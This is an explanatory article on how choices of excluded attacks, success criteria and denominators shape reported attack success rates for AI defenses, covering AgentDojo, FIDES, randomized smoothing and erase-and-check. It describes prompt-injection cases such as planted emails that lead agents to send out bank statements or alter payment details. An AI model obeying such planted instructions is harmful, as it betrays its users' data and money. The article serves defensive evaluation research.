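# How excluded attacks and choices of denominator shape reported AI defense results

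## What a reported defense result measures

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the usual measure of how well an AI system resists people who try to misuse it or turn it against its users. Testers run a set of attacks, count those that work and divide by a total. A company or research group that adds a defense, such as extra training, a filter on incoming text or a rule about which actions need human approval, reports the rate with and without it, hoping for a fall to near zero. Researchers have no common rule for counting successes or choosing the total. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) complained that results on defenses are routinely incomparable from paper to paper because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

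### Attackers, agents and judges

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. For example, when a chatbot declines to write a fake doctor's note, the user, who is the attacker in this case, rewords the request until it complies.

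In a prompt injection, someone other than the user tries to slip an instruction into the material a model is working on. This is possible because the model takes in its instructions and that material as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI to research apartments. Whoever wrote one of the listings has planted text in it to get it picked regardless of the user's preferences, and the user ends up with a poor recommendation.

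The damage from such an attack depends on what the system can do besides produce text. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model specifies (such as searching the inbox or sending a message), and feeds the results back to the model. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an agent to answer the overnight email, and the agent reads a planted message there and sends the user's bank statements to the attacker. The apartment attack, by contrast, is text-only, meaning that it changes what the system tells the user but triggers no unauthorized action.

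A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, what resources the attacker has, and what counts as harm, so changing any of these terms changes which attacks qualify. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for building prompt-injection tests, uses the example of a recruiter who has an agent read job applications. A candidate may describe herself as a security expert in her own résumé. *MetaPI* calls the résumé an attack only if it tells the agent to hire her, because that decision is not hers to make. The same outcome can be an attack or not, depending on who causes it. A biller who changes the amount on its own invoice is acting within its authority, while a stranger who uses an unrelated email to get the agent to pay a different amount is attacking it. The attacker in *MetaPI* may know the agent, the defense and the underlying model,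 but cannot alter the user's own words or intervene once the task is running.

A judge then decides whether each attack worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. For example, a rule can check whether an agent leaked a password by searching the sent mail for the exact string. This search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses a password that the agent spelled out in words. A model that reads the mail may catch that password, but it will make other mistakes.

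Attacks also differ in whether the attacker tailors them to the particular defense. A spam filter that catches all of last year's spam has faced a static attack, one that nobody adjusted to the filter. A spammer who mails himself drafts through the filter and rewrites them until one arrives is running an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents in a simulated office. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on a random part of the user tasks and tried them in the same office on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

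### Four choices behind one number

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put these choices into a formal definition. They write about jailbreaks but mean the idea to apply more widely. A threat model, for them, has three components, (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion. It takes a request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is the undesirable behavior that the test is about and 0 if not.
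- D is a distribution of attacker goals: what attackers ask for, and how often they ask for each thing.
- C stands for the conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information with which the attacker works.

They add a fourth element, aggregation, which is the rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one verdict on that goal. Call the system L and let P be a request drawn from D. If each goal gets a single attempt, the quantity of interest is

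α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ],

the probability that one attempt at a randomly drawn goal succeeds under conditions C. If the attacker gets K attempts and one success is enough, the quantity becomes

α(K) = Pr[ s = 1 for at least one of K responses to P ],

which can only be equal or larger. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues find the name "attack success rate" misleading. What the rate usually reflects is the share of goals met, and a tester can raise it by making a goal easier to meet.

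No tester observes α directly. A tester has a list of n requests standing in for D and a judge J standing in for s, and computes

ASR = (1/n) × [ J(L(P₁); P₁) + … + J(L(Pₙ); Pₙ) ].

An ASR is therefore an estimate, and the quantity it estimates changes whenever any of the four elements changes. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better concerns future patients, and it requires the same measure in both groups. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, adding more patients would not have made the conclusion valid. Published jailbreak research includes such mismatched comparisons, including one that scored a method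 on the best of 392 responses and its rival on a single response.

A criterion can also be perfectly precise and still worthless, like the paper's example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. The list of requests can be flawed too. One benchmark used ten prompts to represent the political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, and its developers reported a success rate of over 80% in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with the policy and found that answering would clearly have violated it for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. A model could therefore do badly on such a list by answering requests that the policy allows.

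The framework's inventors acknowledge that it has a limit, since some tests are not meant to estimate anything. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. This result shows, without any denominator, that none of the 13 was immune, and that would be true even of a model that was hijacked only once in ten thousand attempts.

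### The AgentDojo benchmark

The most popular benchmark for prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings, called suites, each with mock data and working tools: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack (team chat), Travel and Banking. Together the suites contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. The test places the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task.

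Each attack case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same suite. Workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 goals (40 × 6 cases), Slack has 21 × 5, Travel 20 × 7 and Banking 16 × 9, for a total of 629. The number of combinations had passed 900 by 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). An effective Workspace goal can produce up to 40 successes, while an equally effective Banking goal can produce at most 16. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of cases across suites, whose results differ widely. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, while one Travel goal never succeeded.

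Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures. Clean utility, which they call benign utility, is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted ASR is the share of the same 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. An attack that stops the agent from completing the user's task but doesn't achieve the attacker's goal lowers utility under attack and leaves targeted ASR at zero.

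The ASR can be misleading without the utility figures, because a defense that switched the agent off would bring the ASR to 0%. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to be harder to attack, probably in part because a model that fails at the user's tasks also fails at the attacker's. They tried one detector of injected text as a defense, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent did much worse at its ordinary work.

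AgentDojo judges attacks with code that inspects the simulated world after the agent has finished, to check whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Its designers avoided using a model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Code is consistent, but a person still has to choose the rule it applies. The Travel goal that never succeeded required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, which the rule scored as a failure. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) lists another Travel goal, which is to have the agent tell the user to visit a particular hotel. That attack only affects the agent's text, but its success counts as much toward the total as a stolen password.

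NIST averaged attack success rates over five goals it chose for the attacker, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average was 57%, or 80% when NIST tried each attack 25 times. Neither average shows which of the five goals the attacks achieved.

### One invented log, five rates

In this invented log, a defended agent faces 50 attacker goals, each paired with 20 user tasks, for a total of 1,000 attack cases with one attempt each. The judge records a success whenever the agent says what the attacker wanted or tries to carry out the action the attacker wanted. It records 120 successes.

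Ten of the 50 goals are text-only. They make up 200 cases and 80 of the successes. The other 40 goals call for an unauthorized action and make up 800 cases, with 40 successes. In 30 of those 40 successes, a permission check stopped the action before it took effect. All ten text-only goals and 20 of the others succeeded with at least one user task, so the count by goal is 30 of 50.

| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
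|---|---|---|
| Anything the judge recorded (120) | All 1,000 cases | 12% |
| Attempted unauthorized actions (40) | The 800 cases that call for an action | 5% |
| Attempted unauthorized actions (40) | All 1,000 cases | 4% |
| Unauthorized actions that took effect (10) | The 800 cases that call for an action | 1.25% |
| Goals reached at least once (30) | All 50 goals | 60% |

The 5% figure is sound for someone who wants to know how often an attacker can make the agent act. But it doesn't show that text-only attacks worked in 80 of 200 cases (40%), which matters a good deal to anyone who relies on the agent for advice.

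The 4% figure is much less useful because its denominator includes the 200 text-only cases, which by definition cannot count as successes. Adding another thousand such cases would lower the rate to 2% with no change in the agent.

The 1.25% figure depends on the permission check. If the check will run in the finished product, it is part of the defense, and a blocked transfer does the user no harm. But the attacker still got the model to attempt 40 unauthorized actions, so anyone who runs the same model without the check should expect an attack success rate nearer 5%. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) objects to single success rates because they group together an agent that refuses, one that tries to act but is blocked, and one that leaks the data.

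The 60% figure applies to an attacker who wants one particular thing and can wait for the right moment, because each goal gets twenty chances, one with each user task. The agent behaved no worse in this row of the table than in the others.

Testers can produce these figures in three ways. One is to leave out attacks, which removes cases from both the numerator and the denominator and lowers the rate from 12% to 5%. This changes D, or C if testers leave out a kind of attacker, as they do when they try only static attacks. The rate falls here because the omitted attacks succeeded more often than the rest. It would have risen if the testers had left out a category that mostly failed.

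Redefining success keeps every case but changes the verdicts, and so alters s. This is how 12% becomes 4% and 5% becomes 1.25%. Published definitions vary at least this much. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the text gets past the defense's filter, whatever the model does next. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it has its intended effect, even if the monitor under test raises the alarm afterwards.

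Changing the denominator changes the unit being counted without changing any individual verdict. Counting by goal instead of by case raises the log's rate from 12% to 60%. The choice also arises in real evaluations. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo that tried seven attack templates on each of 130 task-goal pairs, for a total of 910 trials, but the reported ASR is the share of the 130 pairs in which at least one template worked.

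Testers can combine these changes. The 1.25% result comes from both leaving out the text-only attacks and not counting blocked actions as successes. A reader who sees only "10 successes in 800 cases" would need three more counts to calculate the 12%: the 200 omitted cases, the 80 successes among them, and the 30 blocked actions.

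## Guarantees that hold only for a stated set of attacks

Researchers sometimes openly exclude some attacks so that the remaining set is narrow enough for them to prove that no attack in it can succeed. This approach comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. By 2014 researchers had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. An input designed to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

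### Small changes to an image

Most research on defenses against adversarial examples uses the same threat model. The attacker receives an image x, chosen at random, whose correct label is y. The attacker may add any change δ up to a fixed size ε (epsilon), and succeeds if the classifier f then gives a wrong label:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The bars stand for a measure of size. One common measure is the largest change to any pixel value, which is typically limited to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the wrong label is the success criterion, the image collection supplies the goals, and ε is the main condition.

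Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Images that it mislabels without any attack count as errors, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy. To measure it, testers have to search for a change to each image that makes the classifier mislabel it, and a weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 defenses that later work had shown to be less robust than reported. An exact search is rarely practical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

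Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within ε alters the label. An image without a proof counts as a failure even if no permitted attack would succeed on it. For a given classifier and ε, the true share of images that withstand every permitted attack therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the measured robust accuracy.

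### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds for a classifier of any size or design. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel. If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the output stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

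R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker would reach this radius by changing 100 pixels by about 16 each. If the split were 99% to 1%, R would be about 1.16.

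The proof uses the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. After a small move, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so "cat" cannot lose many votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest. With two labels, that classifier leaves "cat" with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of size 0.64 gives Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 0.5, the point where "dog" can take over.

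Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They certified 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using the best σ for each radius. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier | Certified share of the images it labels correctly |
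|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 27% |

At radius 0.5, the same certificates amount to 49% or 73%, depending on whether the denominator includes images that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p₁ and p₂ alone cannot support a wider guarantee, because for every change larger than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities would switch its label. The certificate therefore leaves out most rotations, which change many pixel values at once. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even sliding an image sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice, is usually a large change by these measures. A patch, such as a sticker over one corner of the picture, is usually too large as well, and an attacker who submits a wholly different photograph is not starting from x. Patches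 and rotations need their own certificates, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites several for patches and other image transformations.

An attacker can also stay just inside the radius and make the vote so close that the program declines to answer. This may inconvenience the user, but it does not breach the guarantee, which rules out only wrong labels.

### The argument over the distance limit

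Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the error rate within a fixed distance as a measure. They meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Its main convenience is that nobody has to judge the results, because a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat and the original label remains correct. Research groups that use the same images and the same distance limit, ε, can compare their figures directly. The permitted changes are also exactly defined, which makes proofs possible.

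Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom face such a limit. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defenses, and they looked for but did not find a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to an image they had not chosen. Those papers often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, since their viewers will tolerate the cropping.

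In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until one happens to fool the classifier. A defense that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this attack easier. In the smoothing results above, that accuracy falls from 67% at the smallest radius to 44% at the largest, so unmodified images would fool the classifier 56% of the time instead of 33%.

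Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defense for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its own distance limit. They changed only the background around each digit, by any amount, which left the digit readable to people. The defense's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors a classifier makes usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers are present. For one defense, the loss of accuracy was worthwhile if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and kept to the distance limit.

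Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, defend the limit on the size of an attacker's changes because robustness under it is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in general. An attacker who can do anything can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails under the limit will fail without it. They add that researchers who cannot solve a precise problem have little hope of solving a vague one. Their argument is a good reason to take failures under the limit seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust a pass. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that the best defenses were trained directly on distance-limited changes and did not seem to hold up against other kinds.

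The smoothing figures are from 2019, and researchers have kept working on robust accuracy since. But Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the toy problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that many evaluations of defenses still lacked rigor.

### From labels to free text

The distance limit is hard to apply to language models. As Rando and colleagues explain, a classifier has one task and each test image has one right label, so a tester can count successes by comparing labels. A language model produces free text, and whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

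The limit also loses its purpose with chatbots. With images, it rules out trivial successes, such as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the label "dog". But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Researchers therefore usually allow any prompt, but they still have to exclude some trivial successes, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied.

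Some researchers consider the new problem simpler because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define the outputs to prevent.

Researchers can define a set of changes to a prompt and prove a guarantee that holds for that set. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. They considered attacks that add tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, to a harmful request to get it past the safeguards.

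Their procedure, erase-and-check, is simplest when the attacker adds text only at the end. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, removes the last token, runs the filter again, and continues until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the prompt harmful. Suppose the attacker has added six tokens and d is at least six. The version with six tokens removed is then the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognizes that request as harmful. In symbols, for a harmful request P and any added text t of at most d tokens,

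Pr[erase-and-check flags P + t] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P].

Testers can therefore measure the guarantee without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 model as the filter and gave it 520 plain harmful requests, of which it flagged 92%. That figure is the certified accuracy against every possible addition within the limit. The guarantee does not cover the other 8%, which the filter missed even without any disguise.

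A single flag is enough because attackers gain only by making harmful prompts look harmless. Each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm for ordinary users. With d at 20, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to tokens scattered anywhere in the prompt, but the number of versions then grows so fast that allowing for six added tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter.

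The guarantee covers only additions of at most d tokens to the request, so it excludes attacks that reword the request or wrap it in a story longer than that. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future work.

### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

In a prompt injection, the attacker may write the entire planted text, so a limit on added tokens makes little sense. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead studies agents that make a fixed plan from the user's request before they read anything from outsiders. A trusted piece of software, called a monitor, then allows or refuses each use of a tool.

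Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions from outsiders. A classical definition would require that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's private data, which is too strict for a calendar assistant that has to tell people when the user is free.

A leak is a pair of possible secrets (a, b) that the attacker can tell apart by sending the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and seeing different results. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that the agent leaks, though perhaps in response to different content.

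Suppose an agent is meant to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injection makes it send the calendar, the agent is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with an ordinary request. The agent is insecure if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no request would get that code from the reference agent.

Dongol points out that an injection can reveal the whole secret and still pass this definition. This happens if the reference agent accepts a guess at the secret and replies only yes or no, because for any two secrets, some guess tells them apart. A stricter version rejects this case by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

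Every verdict also depends on three explicit axes. Observation is what the attacker sees, which may be only the agent's messages, or also their timing or the monitor's refusals. Control of the model covers which planted instructions the model follows, and when. Injection is what an instruction can do once the model follows it: make a single tool call, run a whole program, or corrupt an answer that the plan relies on. A different position on one axis can reverse the verdict, as in three of Dongol's examples:

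| Axis | Defense | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user approves the exact text of each message | The attacker sees only the content and order of messages | The attacker also sees when each step happens |
| Control of the model | Markings identify text from outsiders | The model ignores instructions in marked text | The model follows them anyway |
| Injection | The monitor withdraws tools after the agent reads outside text | A sandbox discards changes that an injected program makes to the agent's data | Those changes persist and the plan later sends the data |

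Dongol gives verdicts for 25 small example agents, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle. Ten agents are secure, nine leak, and six are secure or leak depending on assumptions like those in the table. For eight of the ten secure agents, the listed verdict covers only the particular attack in the example, although general theorems extend two of those eight verdicts beyond that attack.

The main theorem concerns a monitor that, once the agent reads outside text, permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. An agent with this monitor is relatively secure regardless of its plan or the planted text. But the theorem assumes that each injection makes only one call, that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees only the content and order of messages. A difference in the number of messages alone does not count as a leak.

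The framework also makes seven assumptions about the software around the model:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or alter steps.
- The model can reach tools and outside content only through the monitor.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
- The attacker cannot see any effect of a refused request.
- The agent's internal steps are invisible to the attacker. Displaying a reply to the user must not load an image from the attacker's server, for instance.
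- A new session clears everything the model has retained from outside text.
- Attackers cannot write to the sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does not qualify.

Like a low ASR, a verdict of relative security needs a separate check that the agent still completes its tasks.

The framework covers only leaks. An injection that makes the agent pay a stranger a fixed sum reveals no secret, so it does not count against the agent, but AgentDojo would count it as a successful attack. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

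## Leaving out types of attack when testing AI agents

When an agent has no fixed plan, a planted instruction can change its course at any step. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets such an agent read text from outsiders but restricts what it can do afterwards. They tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark and published both the benchmark's own count of successful attacks and a lower count that left out successes they did not accept as real prompt injections. Readers can therefore see how much the exclusions lowered the count.

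### How FIDES restricts an agent

FIDES is based on information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. The other lists the people who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures. Marco, who has no right to see the figures yet, has written too. A reply based on both emails has the readers

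{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

A model's output is harder to label, because nobody can say reliably which parts of the input led to it. Costa and colleagues assume the worst, and their system works in four steps:

1. A tool returns data, such as an email, with its labels.
2. Once the model reads the data, the whole conversation takes on the stricter labels.
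3. The model requests an action, and the request inherits the conversation's labels.
4. An ordinary program compares the labels with the policy for that action, then carries the action out or blocks it.

A payment is allowed only if the request for it is trusted, so an agent whose model has read a stranger's email can no longer pay anyone. A message can be sent if the request to send it is trusted, or if it includes no untrusted link and all its recipients are already allowed to read the contents. The program applies these rules without using the model, so getting the model to classify a payment as legitimate doesn't help an attacker.

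Costa and colleagues call an agent that follows these steps the basic planner. It soon loses many of its abilities, because one untrusted email blocks all later payments. Their variable-passing planner avoids this by hiding tool results from the model. If the user wants to forward three emails to a colleague, the model receives only a placeholder for the emails and requests a message containing it. The software then fills in the text. The request is still trusted because the emails never reached the model, but this also means the planner cannot act on an email's contents.

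FIDES hides only the data that would tighten the conversation's labels. It can also use a second model, which has no tools, to summarize hidden text or answer a question about it. The result goes into another placeholder and stays untrusted. The main model can open a placeholder if it needs the text to choose its next step, but this makes the conversation untrusted.

### Two counts of the same attacks

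Costa and colleagues ran the three planners on OpenAI's GPT-4o with one fixed attack template. They then checked every attack that AgentDojo scored as successful by hand. Clean utility in this table is the plain average across the four suites.

| Planner | Policy checks | AgentDojo's count | Adjusted count | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 160 | 152 | 84% |
| Variable passing | Off | 12 | 0 | 47% |
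| FIDES | Off | 23 | 21 | 61% |
| Basic | On | 20 | 0 | 42% |
| Variable passing | On | 14 | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES | On | 3 | 0 | 50% |

With checks on, the printed total for the basic planner is 20 successes, but the counts by suite add up to 18 (11 in Travel and 7 in Slack). This error doesn't affect the adjusted count, which is zero in every suite.

Excluding the disputed kinds of attack makes little difference for the unprotected basic planner, where it removes 8 successes out of 160. With policy checks on, it removes every remaining success, because the checks had already stopped most other attacks and only the disputed kinds still succeeded.

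FIDES with checks is clearly the most secure of the three planners by AgentDojo's count, but all three tie at zero by the adjusted count. The argument for FIDES then rests on clean utility, where its lead is modest with GPT-4o but larger with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. With o1, FIDES averages 61%, against 44% for the basic planner and 20% for the variable-passing planner. The variable-passing planner did better with GPT-4o than with o1 partly because GPT-4o guessed, for instance by recommending the right hotel without having seen the ratings.

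Costa and colleagues write in the running text that policy checks "prevent all attacks in the AgentDojo suite", which is true only if the reader accepts the exclusions. In their highlighted finding, they write that enforcement prevents all attacks that violate the policies. This is accurate but almost true by design, because the program exists to block violations. It is still worth testing, since a software fault could let one through.

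### Three reasons for not counting a success

The paper gives three reasons for setting a success aside, with examples of each but no separate counts.

AgentDojo counted some blocked actions as completed. One Slack goal is to have the agent invite someone to the team's workspace, and AgentDojo records a success as soon as the agent calls the invitation tool. The policy check had stopped the call, so nobody received an invitation. Removing these cases corrects a measurement error, and the same correction should apply to any other defense that blocks actions.

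Other actions went ahead because the policy allowed them. One Travel goal is to create a calendar event with no other participants, which FIDES permits because it leaks nothing. FIDES also permits a message to a Slack channel if all the members may already read its contents and it includes no untrusted link. In these cases the attacker achieved the goal set in AgentDojo, so excluding them changes the success criterion from "the agent did what the attacker asked" to "the agent broke the policy".

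That criterion judges the defense by its own policy. A policy that allowed every action would also have an adjusted count of zero, because no attack could violate it. Costa and colleagues answer that an operator can easily change the policy to block such actions. But a stricter policy would probably also block some legitimate tasks, and the clean utility in the table was measured with the looser one. An unwanted calendar entry is a minor nuisance, but a message in the user's name telling colleagues that a meeting has moved could do more harm, even if it contains no link or secret.

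The third reason covers text-only attacks, such as the Travel goal of having the agent recommend a particular hotel. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not protect against these, because they neither change the agent's actions nor leak private data. Excluding them leaves out a whole type of attack, but it seems not to have changed FIDES's result, since all three remaining successful attacks were in Slack and the only text-only goal the paper names is in Travel. AgentDojo contains few text-only goals, however, so the small effect is weak evidence that FIDES resists them.

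The excluded attacks matter more to users of a travel assistant because, by the paper's classification, 90% of the Travel tasks require a model to read untrusted text, such as hotel reviews, and extract something from it. The second model is as easy to mislead as any other. Costa and colleagues mention that an instruction planted in an email could make it return an empty summary.

They have two good points in their defense. They printed both counts, so a reader who rejects an exclusion can use the higher one. Untrusted text also keeps its label all the way to the user, so an application can display a warning or withhold the text. The label would be less useful in settings such as hotel advice, nearly all of which comes from strangers' reviews, because an honest recommendation and a planted one would carry the same warning. They also didn't test whether users would heed the warning.

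Microsoft has since described the scope of FIDES both narrowly and broadly. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Microsoft's software for building agents, and advises developers that they can do without it if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer. Microsoft's other post says that barring untrusted data from influencing consequential actions "closes off prompt injection", which is true only if text-only attacks don't count as prompt injections.

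The AgentDojo tests also used a weaker rule than the one in that post. For payments, the program checked the label on the request to pay but ignored the labels on the details, such as the account number. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the second model extracts the account number from the bill. A line planted in the bill could change that number, and the payment would still pass the check. FIDES can also require the details to be trusted, but then the agent could not pay an outsider's bill without the user's approval.

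### Properties that defenses protect

Costa and colleagues cover two kinds of harm, unauthorized actions and leaks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 defenses by which of the three traditional computer security properties they protect. All 41 protect integrity, which here means that the agent does only what its user intended. Only 17 also protect confidentiality, and none protects availability, the system's ability to keep working when people need it.

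An attack on availability might trap an agent in an endless loop or make it reason at great length, at the user's expense. Attack papers rarely study this either. Of the 37 in the survey, 30 target integrity and only two target availability. A defense tested without availability attacks is therefore typical of the field, but its ASR doesn't measure how easily an outsider could stop the agent from working.

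The defenses also cover integrity less completely than the figure of 41 out of 41 suggests. In most benchmarks, the user's request fully specifies the task, but real tasks often depend on what the agent finds along the way, as when a user asks it to cancel a trip if the forecast is bad or to follow the setup instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defenses cannot handle such tasks. They built AgentPI, a benchmark of these tasks, and tested eight defenses on it with GPT-4o-mini.

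Two of the defenses, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly all attacks that switch the agent to a different tool. They did little against attacks that altered a detail of a permitted action, faked the condition on which the agent was to act, or skewed a comparison such as finding the lowest price. In these cases the agent uses a tool that the user authorized, so checking whether the tool is permitted does not detect the attack. The altered account number in the FIDES example is this kind of attack, although Wang and colleagues did not test FIDES. With Progent, the agent also completed less than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. A benchmark without such tasks would show neither the successful attacks nor the low completion rate.

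### Attacks without an instruction

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing platform that mainly covers text-only attacks. Its four categories of attacker goal are to show the user a phishing link, promote a product, pretend that the user's access has expired, and fake a technical failure. *FIDES* would exclude most of these if the agent only replied to its user. But real attackers commonly have these goals, and models often comply. When Geng and colleagues inserted the attacker's instruction into a document without disguising it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it 31% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 70%.

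Geng and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker's goal resembles the user's task. The user asks a factual question, and the system answers it using retrieved documents in which the attacker has planted a false answer. The planted text may contain no instruction. The table compares this attack with plain inserted instructions on the same questions, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

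| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, inserted instruction | ASR, false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 49% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 91% | 10% | 67% |
| SecAlign++ | 78% | 5% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 83% | 30% | 78% |
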